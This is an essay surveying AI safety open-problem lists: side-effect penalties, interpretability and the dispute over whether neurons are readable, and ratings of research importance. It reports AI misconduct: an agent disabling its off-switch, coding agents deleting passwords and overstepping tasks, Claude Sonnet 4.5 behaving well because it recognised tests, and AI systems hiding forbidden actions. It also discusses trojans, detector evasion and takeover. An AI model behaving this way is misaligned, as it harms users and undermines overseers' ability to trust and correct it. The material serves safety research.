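$$\frac{1}{N} \sum_{x} \max\big(0,\; R(b, x) - R(c, x)\big)$$

Here $b$ is the baseline state, $c$ the current state and $N$ the number of possible states, and $R(b, x)$ is how easily the agent can get from $b$ to state $x$. Suppose the world consists of two vases, each whole or broken, and let $R$ be 1 if the agent can reach a state and 0 otherwise. With both vases whole, the agent can reach all four states. After breaking one vase it can reach two states, and after breaking both it can reach only one. The penalty is therefore 0.5 for breaking one vase and 0.75 for breaking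 both, while the simple measure gives 1 in each case.

Relative reachability in this exact form is practical only in small grid worlds, because it requires calculations for every pair of states. The difficulty of defining passivity also recurred. If an agent driving on a winding road does nothing, the car crashes, so the agent receives no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, since the crash would have spilled it anyway.

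In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) measured an action's impact by how much it changes the agent's ability to pursue a set of other goals, instead of how much it changes the state of the world. Their method, attainable utility preservation, penalises these changes in ability. Five random goals were enough in their grid worlds, which suggests that very different goals depend on many of the same conditions. The method penalises gains in ability as well as losses, because an agent that avoids being switched off gains the ability to pursue its goals for longer. But in their test, an agent using the simplest version still disabled its off-switch, because the penalty compared only one step at a time and missed most of the delayed effect.

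Grid worlds are far simpler than anything people want to use. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced more complex test environments and described side effects as a large, unsolved problem. Within a year, *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) showed that attainable utility preservation could work on four SafeLife tasks using only one random goal. The agent completed its tasks and avoided many side effects with modest overhead.

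That year the DeepMind group also changed its advice about baselines. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) argued that side effects matter because people may want the agent to do something else in the same place afterwards. In one of their examples, an agent opens the front door to go to the shop, and wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. Under the step-by-step comparison, the agent receives the penalty for the vase as soon as it opens the door. Closing the door doesn't remove the penalty, so the agent has no reason to do it. They recommended running the comparison from the start of the task instead. How to choose the baseline in general remained an open question.

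Within four years, researchers had turned a paragraph about a vase into precise questions, found faults in several answers and corrected one of their own recommendations. A student could have followed or joined this work at any stage. But the methods were designed for agents with numerical rewards, and people now instruct language-model agents in ordinary language. Anwar and colleagues expect side effects in these agents because such instructions leave so much unsaid. According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), most work on side effects in language-model agents has tested finished systems and paid less attention to training.

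Some of these tests closely resemble the vase experiment. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked four coding agents to tidy a folder that contained rubbish, project files and the only copy of some important passwords, and three of them deleted the passwords. In a larger set of tests, Claude Code never went beyond its task when the prompt spelled out what it was allowed to touch. With only that passage removed, it went beyond its task in 17.1% of cases. Telling an agent its limits can therefore hide the problem a researcher wants to study, which is why the 2016 experiment required that the agent not be told about the vases.

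*VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) contains 150 coding tasks, each with a hidden test for one particular kind of damage. One task asks for a script that adds the contents of one file to another and won't add them twice if someone runs it again. One agent did this by emptying the first file. Leading agents completed 95% of the tasks on average, but only 37% without causing the damage tested for. Chen and colleagues built the benchmark from tasks on which weaker agents had already caused damage, so the results show that better agents often repeat those mistakes, but not how often agents cause damage in everyday use.

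The early methods still have some influence. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts the idea behind attainable utility preservation so that several weaker overseers can restrain a stronger language-model agent. But the side-effects entry has prompted more research than progress toward a solution. Ten years on, frontier agents still quite often cause damage that nobody told them to avoid.

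### Warnings against bad simplifications

Simplified problems are useful until people forget what they left out. Hendrycks and colleagues give a warning about adversarial robustness, the study of inputs that someone has altered to make a model fail. Most of this research allows an attacker to add only a small change $\delta$ to an input, with

$$\|\delta\|_p \leq \varepsilon$$

In one common version, this means that no pixel of an image may change by more than $\varepsilon$. The rule is precise and makes defences easy to compare, but real attackers have no reason to follow it. Someone trying to get an image past a copyright filter can rotate it, which changes many pixels by far more than $\varepsilon$ but leaves the picture recognisable. Malware doesn't have to resemble a harmless program either, as long as it gets past the detector.

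Hendrycks and colleagues accept that simplified problems help drive progress, but advise researchers not to focus too much on any one of them. They suggest studying attacks people can see, attacks the defender did not expect, and attackers who can query a model but not look inside it.

Anwar and colleagues are similarly careful about in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a task from its prompt. Some theories of how it works assume training data much simpler than natural language. One mathematical result shows that a fairly small model could approximate any continuous function given the right prompt, so it might be impossible to fully protect such a model against misuse. But the proof uses specially constructed weights and unrealistically long prompts. One question they leave for readers to investigate is whether ordinary training produces anything similar.

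### The argument for tractable work

Researchers can't easily tell whether a new idea has helped with a problem until they have a way to measure it. Once they do, many people can try ideas independently and compare results. The sushi belt provided such a measure for interference with other people's actions. Designing a measure can therefore be one of the most useful things a newcomer does, particularly for a problem that is no longer hopelessly vague but not yet routine. The measure may still be a bad one, as the power button shows.

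Safety researchers also have to work in stages. They notice a problem, describe it clearly, find a way to measure it, try solutions, find their flaws, and often redefine the problem. They can't leave all of this until very capable AI exists. Hendrycks and colleagues add that other people need time to find faults in proposed solutions. Reviewers accepted Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem, for example, and years passed before anyone found the error. Citing a report for the US Department of Defense, they also say that engineers make about 75% of the most critical safety decisions early in a system's development. The internet's first designers paid little attention to security, and decades of patches have not fully made up for it.

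Another argument is that judging every proposal against an infinitely capable AI rules out almost all practical work, because such an AI could get round any defence. Defenders will have better AI too, so the outcome depends on how large the gap is between attackers' and defenders' capabilities, and whether it is growing. People who protect computer networks don't expect any single defence to be perfect, so they try to make attacks harder and combine several defences. If three defences each stop 90% of attacks and fail independently, only one attack in 1,000 gets through all three.

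Thinking only about superintelligence can also distract people from what they could do before it exists, such as building safety into earlier systems or encouraging their engineers to take safety seriously. Extinction is irreversible, but its probability may be anywhere between zero and one, and work that lowers it is worthwhile even if some risk remains.

This is a good reply to anyone who rejects research only because it wouldn't stop an all-powerful AI. It is less effective against Yudkowsky, whose argument requires only an AI capable enough that people can't correct its failures. If one system gets far ahead of all the others, including those that people use for defence, it might find a single way round all three defences. They would then fail together, and the figure of one in 1,000 would no longer hold. The case for partial defences is strongest if no AI gets that far ahead.

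Tractable work carries its own risk, because some research that makes AI safer also makes it more capable. Suppose a student trains a model to be more truthful. The model may become more honest about what it believes or better calibrated, which makes it safer. It may also know more, which makes it more useful for every purpose, including harmful ones. The student should measure general ability as well as safety, and check that safety has improved by more than the gain in ability would explain.

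### Causes outside the model

Even a good technical measure can miss why an accident happened. Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, compared three of the five 2016 problems with real cases. They cite nothing published after 2020, so their criticism does not cover the 2016 list's successors.

In March 2018 an Uber self-driving car on a test drive killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. Raji and Dobbe treat this as a case of unsafe exploration, because the company was using public roads to collect data for a system it was still developing. News reports concentrated on the software, which had failed to identify a pedestrian outside a crosswalk. But the human operator, who was supposed to step in, was looking at a phone. Managers could check recordings of operators but rarely did, and the US National Transportation Safety Board officially attributed the crash to an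 inadequate safety culture. A better exploration algorithm would therefore have dealt with only part of the problem.

A 2016 Tesla crash in Florida was similar in some ways. The car did not distinguish the white side of a truck from the sky. The driver could have overridden the system at any time, but he had come to rely on it too much and did nothing.

Other cases don't look much like accidents. Raji and Dobbe illustrate side effects with the Netflix Prize, a competition to improve the company's film recommendations. The competition exposed subscribers' private viewing records, and some subscribers sued. Netflix gained from better recommendations while its subscribers bore the risk, so the conflict was between people with unequal power. Raji and Dobbe also note that harm can begin before anyone uses a model, for example when companies collect millions of faces without consent or pay people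 badly to label disturbing images.

Raji and Dobbe chose IBM's Watson system for cancer treatment to illustrate the problem of objectives that take a lot of work to check. A Texas hospital spent \$62 million on the system over five years. Privacy law kept its developers from using patient records, so they relied on medical guidelines and journal articles. When evidence from very few patients led doctors to treat lung cancer with a new drug, Watson did not change its recommendations. The programme ended before any doctor was confident enough to use Watson on real patients. Raji and Dobbe suggest that some tasks may be unsuitable for machine learning, a possibility that a list of technical problems can easily lead students to overlook.

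They conclude that researchers should study how engineers build and maintain systems, test their ideas about safety against real cases, and consider everyone a system affects as well as its designers. A few selected cases can show that the 2016 vocabulary is incomplete, but not how often institutions are the main cause of failure. Amodei and colleagues also limited their subject deliberately, and said they strongly supported work on privacy, fairness and policy. Still, someone who reads only their paper could conclude that safety is mostly a matter of better objectives and training.

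Qu and colleagues' 2026 results support the wider view. They found that the product around a model often mattered more than the model itself. OpenHands, which asks before it continues, overstepped in 0.2% to 4.5% of runs, depending on the model. The three more permissive products overstepped in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs.

The 2021 list partly addresses Raji and Dobbe's objections. Hendrycks and colleagues discuss competitive pressure at length, citing Boeing, which took shortcuts on the 737 MAX to keep up with its rivals; two crashes killed 346 people. They also want models to express uncertainty well enough for human operators to know when to override them, which is relevant to the Tesla case. But the projects they propose are technical, and none would have made Uber's managers check the recordings. Even under systemic safety, they propose machine-learning tools for cybersecurity and for improving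 institutions' decisions. They chose technical projects because they expected most of their readers to be technical researchers.

Anwar and colleagues go much further. About a third of their challenges concern society, including whose values a model should reflect, how people come to rely on it too much, and what governments should do. Their definitions still leave a gap, because alignment depends on the developer's intentions and safety covers only unplanned harm. Netflix chose to release its subscribers' records, so a system that served the company's purposes could count as aligned even though the subscribers had good reason to object. Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that conflicts between developers and other people are very important, but students who use their definitions need to remember that alignment in this sense does not settle those conflicts.

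## Open-problem lists in interpretability

A beginner who wants a quick result can look inside a model instead of testing its behaviour. Much of the work in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of the field that does this, needs little equipment. Students can train a tiny network themselves or download a larger one that is already trained. A typical experiment is to switch off one component and see how the output changes, so finding out that a guess is wrong may take only an afternoon.

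If a small network's task has only a few hundred possible inputs, a student can also test an explanation on all of them, which nobody can do for a model that reads ordinary text. Students therefore find out unusually quickly whether an explanation holds, and it's fairly easy to write down a problem that a stranger can pick up and finish.

### Nanda's 200 problems

Neel Nanda, one of the field's founders and now at Google DeepMind, wrote *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* as a series of posts in 2022 and 2023. He wrote it mainly for people new to the field. Each post covers one area, such as very small language models or networks that do arithmetic. It explains why Nanda cares about the area, then gives practical tips, resources and the problems themselves. He stars the ones that excite him most and rates their difficulty:

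- **A:** a good first problem, which might take a few days to two weeks after some initial study
- **B:** within a beginner's reach, but likely to take several weeks or more
- **C:** harder or vaguer, and possibly a two- or three-month project for an intern
- **D:** an ambitious idea that somebody still has to turn into a project

Nanda calls these ratings rough guesses, and they don't measure importance. Many of the A problems concern networks trained on simple algorithms, an area that excited him less than some others but that he thought was a great place to practise.

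Nanda noticed that newcomers tend to make one of two mistakes. Some believe they must master a long list of skills before trying any research. Others expect research to be easy and decide they aren't cut out for it when they get stuck. He tells both groups to pick a problem they find exciting and to count a failed project as a success if they learn a lot from it. He also warns that research skill is especially hard to gain without a mentor, which a list can't provide.

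### Finding the larger of two numbers

Problem 3.5, rated A, is to work out how a small transformer finds the smaller or larger of two whole numbers. Transformers are the kind of network behind today's language models. If the task is to find the larger of two digits, there are only 100 possible pairs. The student trains a one-layer model on most of them and holds back the rest to check that it hasn't just memorised the answers.

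The part to investigate is the attention head, a component that copies information from the two digits to the position where the model gives its answer. The head assigns each digit a score, and the scores decide how much it copies from each. If digits $m$ and $n$ have scores $s(m)$ and $s(n)$, and the head ignores everything else, the share for $m$ is

$$\frac{e^{s(m)}}{e^{s(m)} + e^{s(n)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s(m) - s(n))}}$$

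Nanda suggests asking how you would set the weights by hand. One easy design gives larger digits higher scores and outputs whichever digit the head copied most strongly. Suppose the score rises by 2 with each digit from 0 to 9. With 7 and 3, the head takes 99.97% of its information from the 7. With 7 and 6, it takes only 88%, so the model still answers 7, but with lower probability.

This is only a guess about the trained model, but the student can now test it. The student can check whether the scores in the weights rise with the digit, and whether overwriting the shares so that the head copies from the smaller digit changes the answer to the smaller digit. The guess also predicts where the model will be unsure. If 4 and 5 ended up with nearly the same score, the model should be unsure about that pair and much surer about 4 and 9. If the guess passes these tests, the student has a first result,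 a short rule that accounts for the model's answers to all 100 pairs.

The *200 Concrete Problems In Interpretability Spreadsheet*, where readers record their work on Nanda's list, links to a notebook on this problem. It also mentions some work towards using Coq, a language for computer-checked proofs, to state the explanation for a list of numbers. The problem is still used as an exercise. Bau Lab's monthly series, *Mech Interp Puzzles*, includes a version with a trained model and starter code.

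The guess can also turn out to be wrong in an interesting way. Nanda had trained a small transformer on modular addition, the arithmetic of clocks, and did not expect what he found. The model turned numbers into angles and added the angles with trigonometric identities such as

$$\cos(\alpha + \beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$$

On a 12-hour clock each hour is 30°, so 9 + 5 becomes 270° + 150° = 420°. That is the same direction as 60°, or 2 o'clock.

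The same model helped explain why networks like it first memorise their training examples and then, after a long time, seem to learn the general rule quite suddenly. Nanda found that the general method had been forming slowly inside the network while the test results stayed flat. This is relevant to the worry in Section 2 that several AI models in a row might look harmless and the next one might not. Researchers could see a gradual change behind a sudden one in this case, but only in a tiny model and after someone had worked out what to look for.

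### What the 2025 review adds

Someone who has solved a few of Nanda's problems may reasonably wonder whether the same methods work on models that matter. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, by Sharkey and colleagues, is then more useful. Apollo Research compiled this review for the research funder Schmidt Sciences. It combines the views of many authors, who didn't necessarily agree with all of it.

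The review has sections on methods, applications and socio-technical problems. The methods section describes reverse engineering as dividing a network into parts, describing what each part does and checking the descriptions. All three steps are easy for the two-digit model, because it has one attention head and 100 inputs. In a large model, nobody is sure what the parts are. Checking is harder too, because other parts can compensate when one is removed. When researchers delete an important attention head in GPT-2 Small, an early language model, a later head takes over some of its work, so the deleted head looks less important than it was.

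The applications part covers what people could do with better methods, such as monitoring a model for signs of dangerous reasoning or predicting how it will behave in new situations. The socio-technical part includes the question of how governments and companies could use the results. Readers will learn which of the field's usual methods they shouldn't trust yet, which is hard to learn from toy problems because the methods mostly work there. But they will have a harder time finding an obvious first experiment than they would in Nanda's list.

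### The dispute over neurons

The question of how to divide a network into parts has an obvious answer, which most of the field had rejected. A neuron in a language model computes one number, called its activation, and then adds a fixed vector multiplied by that number to the model's running internal state:

$$x \leftarrow x + a\,w$$

Here $x$ is the internal state, $a$ is the activation and $w$ is the neuron's fixed vector. If every neuron represented one recognisable thing, researchers could interpret a model one neuron at a time.

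Early results made this look hopeless. In InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, one neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) concluded that neurons are not a natural unit for human understanding. A rater scored the neurons of a small language model for interpretability on a 14-point scale, and the median score was 0. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons represents unrelated concepts with the same neurons.

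Researchers therefore trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the model's internal state as a sum of a few features chosen from a large dictionary:

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Each $d_i$ is the direction for one feature, $f_i(x)$ is that feature's strength, and $b$ is a constant. At any moment, most features have a strength of zero. In July 2024 Nanda added a note that his list was fairly out of date, giving its omission of sparse autoencoders as his example. In January 2025 Sharkey and colleagues wrote that networks do not naturally decompose into neurons.

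In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company, challenged that view, though he had helped produce the original evidence for it. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he says that he and a colleague found a circuit in InceptionV1 in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. They thought the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to recover. He now says that no later neuron reads that combination, and that as far as he knows nobody has published a second example.

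He also retrained InceptionV1 with ordinary improvements to its design, keeping its size and training data the same. He had originally found almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer, and now 99–100% of them were easy to interpret. For the language model Qwen3-32B, a preliminary audit covered neuron "poles", which count a neuron's positive and negative activations separately:

| Share of neuron poles | Cammarata's estimate |
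|---|---|
| One main job, often with small related offshoots | roughly 90% |
| Two related jobs | about 7% |
| Not yet understood | about 2–4% |

These figures depend heavily on what counts as one job, as Cammarata says. One of his neurons first detected the letters "iy", came to detect "diy" and then responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". This history explains the neuron's behavior, but a researcher who sees it fire still has to work out which of its triggers is present. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and doesn't think much depends on the exact percentages.

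A month later, in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Anthropic researchers Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what each neuron adds to the output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in a Llama model fires for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel of John, and in both cases it adds "John". In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This figure isn't comparable with Cammarata's 90%, because he classified neurons and they classified individual occasions on which neurons fired.

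They also tested two other objections to neurons. When they moved a neuron's output to another layer, it usually kept roughly the same meaning. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but most of them represented something related to the fact, so a fact can be spread across many neurons and still be readable.

Goodfire's own technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested whether researchers can make predictions from neurons in another Qwen model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Setting the weakest 92.2% of activations to zero on each run increased the model's loss by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote short descriptions of individual neurons. Given a description, a judge model could tell with 95% accuracy which passages made the neuron fire and which were random text. This is an easy test, because the description "Colorado"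 will pass it even if the neuron also fires for Utah. In a harder test, researchers used the descriptions to write passages that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in 10 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of ordinary text. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons have several unrelated meanings.

Their sparsity figure comes from a single model, and it looks less impressive in others. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss in 23 open models and measured how many neurons each had to keep. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B kept about 7.8% of the neurons in the parts it was using. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell with size, from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the largest still needed about twenty times as many neurons for each token as the smallest. A researcher might understand each of those neurons and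 still struggle to explain how they produced an answer together.

Other researchers are sceptical for similar reasons. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, Chris Potts of Stanford University called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch that leaves the underlying problems as hard as before. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers currently understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models.

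The old premise was at least too strong. A newcomer who accepted it in early 2025 would probably have studied sparse autoencoders and had no reason to look at neurons. They would have missed an informative experiment that needed few resources, retraining an old image network. They might also have missed how little evidence there was for one of the field's best-known examples. Nanda's "outdated" list begins with eight problems about understanding individual neurons. Its spreadsheet lists no work on any of them, although some people may have worked on them without adding their names.

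### Two teams change their priorities

Before the dispute over neurons began, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind had already moved away from the larger goal behind much of this work, which was to reverse-engineer networks completely (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*). Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda, reports that Nanda considers the field's most ambitious vision "probably dead".

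Much of the explanation concerns sparse autoencoders, on which the team spent a large part of 2024. They measured progress by how accurately the features reproduced a model's activations. Accuracy improved, and perfect reproduction would have been excellent, but nobody could say how much a smaller error mattered. They learned more by trying to use the features. For example, they had predicted that a classifier built from the features would cope better with unfamiliar data, and this mostly proved false. Sparse autoencoders did help people discover things they hadn't thought to look for, such as a goal that other researchers had hidden in a model.

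The team now starts with a "North Star", a goal that would help make advanced AI go well, and chooses a proxy task that gives evidence of progress towards it. Researchers try the simplest method first. Their main example comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which showed no misaligned behaviour at all. The model had become good at recognising tests and was behaving well because of it. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic took a pair of contrasting prompts and found the difference $v$ between the internal states they produced. They then subtracted a multiple of it while the model ran:

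$$h' = h - \alpha v$$

Here $h$ is the internal state, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly the change applies. The model misbehaved in about 8% of cases when its awareness of the test was partly suppressed. Lindsey's team had only a partial understanding of the model, and this simple method did at least as well as sparse autoencoders. It's hard to rule out that side effects of the intervention, rather than reduced awareness, caused some of the misbehavior. Nanda and colleagues point out this difficulty for this kind of work.

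Proxy tasks can mislead people, just as reward functions can in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. A lie detector that detects only thoughts like "I should lie now" might score perfectly on a benchmark and miss a careful liar. Nanda and colleagues tell researchers to keep looking for gaps between the task and the goal, and to replace the task when it stops tracking the goal.

The advice in the 2025 post would change how a newcomer uses Nanda's earlier list. In 2022 he recommended finding an exciting problem and playing with a model. The 2025 post still allows for curiosity but suggests limiting it to about two weeks, after which the researcher should find a task that tests the insight or move on. The digit exercise is still good practice, but as a research project it would now need a reason to think the result applies to a model people use.

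Anthropic's team made a similar change over the following year. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a shift from trying to fully explain how networks work to research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models have begun to do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, so people who read a model's written reasoning may miss more. Another reason is that AI systems have attacked real computers and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what the model was "thinking" at the time. The team still does some basic research on how models think and generalise.

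Both teams changed course partly because earlier methods had disappointed them and partly because AI had changed. In 2022, no available model reliably recognised safety tests and behaved better during them, so students couldn't study this behaviour and a list from that time could hardly have included it as a project.

Cammarata's results don't simply reverse these decisions, because they address only some of the reasons Nanda and colleagues gave for why complete reverse engineering seemed out of reach. If neurons are readable, superposition and the errors in sparse autoencoders matter less. But models would still compensate for damage, and researchers would still have to follow an agent through long chains of reasoning and many uses of outside tools. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that neurons could be useful without a complete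 account of the model. Neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Using neurons to change a model's behaviour worked about as well as using trained methods.

### Seeing a dangerous plan and preventing one

Yudkowsky's objection to interpretability in *AGI Ruin* applies whether or not neurons are readable. In point 25 he says that nobody knows what is going on inside large networks, and that graphs of attention don't reveal whether an AI was planning to kill people. The digit exercise produces that kind of graph. The work on Sonnet 4.5 comes closer to his question because it addressed why a model was behaving well.

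Point 26 is harder to answer. If researchers find that a system has a plan to kill everyone but is still too weak to carry it out, they can refuse to run it, but a less careful developer may build another one within a couple of years. The researchers also still wouldn't know how to build a stronger system without such a plan.

Even with a good detector, the share of misaligned models among those that pass depends heavily on how often training produces them. As an invented example, suppose a detector catches 90% of misaligned models and never rejects an aligned one. If half of a developer's training runs produce misaligned models, about 9% of the models that pass will be misaligned. If 99% of the runs do, about 91% of the models that pass the same detector will be misaligned.

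Interpretability researchers' best reply is that studying a model's internals can also improve its training. Lindsey's team tries to trace unwanted behaviour to its causes and to anticipate how training will affect alignment. If researchers learn that a certain kind of example taught a model to hide its mistakes, they can change the examples instead of only refusing to run the model. Lindsey also writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", which is close to what Yudkowsky expected. Finding out why this happens in current models would help with the next ones, but it wouldn't show that the same fix works in a much more capable system.

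Developers could also misuse a good detector by training a model against it, which would favour bad thoughts that the detector misses. This was Yudkowsky's point 27, and there is a mild version of it in recent work on "unlearning", which developers use to make a model forget dangerous knowledge, such as how to carry out cyberattacks. Shone and Dunlap found that most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and studying neurons helped show how. A developer who checked only the model's test answers could have believed that the knowledge was gone. That is a good reason to keep some interpretability tools out of training and use them only to check the result.

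## Lists that rate importance as well as tractability

A list can describe a danger next to a project that might reduce it, and give reasons to doubt that the project would help, so newcomers can study dangers and projects together. Woodside and Hendrycks came close to this in 2022 with *Open Problems in AI X-Risk*, which adapts the 2021 list for readers concerned about extinction.

The post discusses extinction openly, unlike the 2021 paper, which had a less receptive academic audience. But it leaves out specific project ideas for brevity, so a student also needs the paper.

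Each entry first describes the problem, the motivation for working on it, current research, and what more advanced research could look like. Woodside and Hendrycks then rate the problem's importance, neglectedness and tractability, and consider whether general progress in AI would help with it and whether work on it would speed up AI in general. Each entry ends with a section called "Criticisms". They don't agree with every criticism, but they want readers to know the arguments against each area.

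### Power-averseness

One entry is about training AI systems not to gain more power than they need. Gaining power is a typical case of instrumental convergence, and power-seeking systems are also more useful, which gives people a reason to build them. Such a system with the wrong goals could permanently disempower humanity.

Woodside and Hendrycks suggest that before an agent starts a task, other models could predict what kinds of power it will need and how much. An agent that books flights, for example, needs a payment card but not access to the company's payroll. Developers could then penalise the agent for taking more power than predicted.

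The list gives the problem of AI seeking power three dots out of three for importance, because a system with little power does less damage and is easier to shut down. The problem also gets three dots for neglectedness, since only a handful of people were working on it. It gets two for tractability because, although nobody had yet tried most of the easy ideas, the work depends on AI that makes long sequences of decisions, which was a less developed area in 2022. According to the list, the problem should get worse as AI improves, because seeking power will work better.

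The neglectedness rating may be slightly too high. Woodside and Hendrycks knew of research on power-seeking and on resistance to being switched off, but of no other attempt to make models averse to power. Attainable utility preservation, the 2019 method that penalises gains in an agent's abilities, looks like one. A student who knew both the list and this method could start with the test in which an agent using the method's simplest version still disabled its off-switch.

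The entry ends with two criticisms. One is that no army or company will want to limit its own power unless its rivals do the same. The other is that the drive for power is impossible to counteract, which is close to Yudkowsky's view. The entry gives little argument for either and no reply, so the reader has to work out what would settle each one. Experiments could count against the second criticism, but even a perfect method for counteracting the drive for power would not answer the first.

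In other entries, the criticisms concern the link between the project and the danger. Trojans are models trained to behave normally until they meet a secret trigger. Researchers study them as a small-scale version of an AI that cooperates until nobody can stop it. But an AI's own plans may be hidden very differently from a trigger that a person planted, so a detector built for planted triggers might miss them. According to the entry on honest AI, if developers select strongly for models that are both powerful and honest, they might get models that tend to seek power without knowing it and could therefore truthfully deny having any plan to take over.

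### Multiplying the dots

In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) put the ratings for the same twelve problems into one table. They consider a problem more important if progress on it would reduce many of the ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. A problem is more likely to be neglected if most researchers lack the skills for it or don't think it respectable, and more likely to be tractable if researchers have a benchmark and are making progress on it. By that standard, someone who builds a good benchmark makes a problem more tractable for everyone else.

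Hendrycks and Mazeika don't combine the dots. Multiplying them is a simple way to see how much each factor matters:

| Problem | Importance | Neglectedness | Tractability | Product | Product without tractability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest AI | 3 | 3 | 2 | 18 | 9 |
| Power-averseness | 3 | 3 | 2 | 18 | 9 |
| Moral decision-making | 3 | 3 | 2 | 18 | 9 |
| Cyberdefence | 2 | 3 | 3 | 18 | 6 |
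| Anomaly detection | 3 | 2 | 2 | 12 | 6 |
| Trojans | 3 | 2 | 2 | 12 | 6 |
| Improving leaders' decisions | 2 | 3 | 2 | 12 | 6 |
| Value clarification | 3 | 3 | 1 | 9 | 9 |
| Cooperative AI | 3 | 3 | 1 | 9 | 9 |
| Adversarial robustness | 3 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| Interpretable uncertainty | 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Transparency | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

Transparency, which includes interpretability, comes last. Cyberdefence ties for first despite its lower importance, because it is the only problem with three dots for tractability. Without tractability, it drops to 6, while cooperative AI and value clarification (building AI that can do original moral philosophy) rise to joint first. Soares would leave feasibility out of the first decision, so he would get a different ranking from the same dots.

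Nine of the twelve problems have three dots for importance, so the ratings separate few of them. That's understandable, since people list problems they consider important. But a student can't learn from the table whether power-averseness matters more than adversarial robustness, a difference Yudkowsky's readers would probably consider enormous.

Multiplying also assumes that three dots are worth three times as much as one. Woodside and Hendrycks guess that interpretable uncertainty has perhaps half an order of magnitude more researchers than anomaly detection, or roughly three times as many. The two areas are one dot apart for neglectedness. If every dot stood for a factor of three, honest AI would be rated 27 times as promising as transparency instead of six times.

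Hendrycks and Mazeika call the values rough estimates that will probably change.

### Filling in a risk sheet

The same paper contains a questionnaire, the "x-risk sheet", for researchers to fill in about their own work. Its 15 questions cover how the work might reduce existential risk and whether it improves safety more than it improves AI in general.

A student would first have to explain what the calibrated speech recogniser from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* has to do with existential risk. Hendrycks and Mazeika offer a possible answer by comparing a model's confidence to the dials in a chemical plant. If operators can't trust the dials, they ignore them and miss the warning signs. This effect is indirect, and the sheet has a separate question for indirect effects because accidents in complex systems rarely have one root cause.

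The student must then describe a scenario in which the research would prevent a sudden, large-scale loss of life, or at least be highly beneficial. Such a scenario is probably harder to describe for work on a speech recogniser. Next, the student ticks boxes for possible weaknesses, such as results that depend on strong theoretical assumptions, or a method that companies would be tempted to drop because it makes their AI less useful. The student also has to think of a way the work could do harm by hastening more capable AI or a catastrophe.

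The paper includes completed sheets for five earlier papers. One is for Jiminy Cricket, a set of text adventure games that Hendrycks, Mazeika and others built to test whether agents behave morally. In the sheet, they acknowledge two things that a results section would normally leave out. The games offer few opportunities to seek power, and the researchers sped up a widely used software library to run their experiments, which slightly helps research on general capabilities.

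The sheet's obvious weakness is that researchers assess their own projects, and an imaginative student can connect almost any project to extinction. Hendrycks and Mazeika say that no single answer settles whether a project is relevant, and they chose the five papers as examples of work that reduces risk. The sheet would be more useful if someone else challenged the answers. Hendrycks and Mazeika suggest that researchers write down what would change their minds, which gives a critic somewhere to start.

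### Areas worth learning from

The dots don't distinguish between what a project contributes and what the student learns from it. Andrew Critch (2020), in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, scored these separately for ten areas. "Helpfulness" depends on what people are likely to do with the results and whether that reduces the risk of extinction or something comparably bad. "Educational value" is how much someone concerned about that risk would learn by studying the area or contributing to it. He calls the scores "entirely subjective". Seven of the ten areas are:

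| Area | Helpfulness | Educational value |
|---|---|---|
| Accountability | 8/10 | 3/10 |
| Interpretability | 8/10 | 6/10 |
| Computational social choice (algorithms for group decisions) | 7/10 | 7/10 |
| Side effects | 4/10 | 4/10 |
| Agent foundations | 3/10 | 8/10 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | 2/10 | 6/10 |
| Robustness to distributional shift | 1/10 | 4/10 |

Agent foundations is the mathematical study of agents and how they make decisions. Critch gives it the highest educational value of all because it is the best at exposing faulty assumptions. In one of his examples, AI systems make important decisions, or people delegate tasks to them, a million times. If each occasion is safe with probability $p$ and they are independent, being even 55% sure that none ends in catastrophe requires

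$$p^{1{,}000{,}000} = 0.55$$

so $p$ must be about 99.99994%. A test with a thousand safe results would come nowhere near establishing that.

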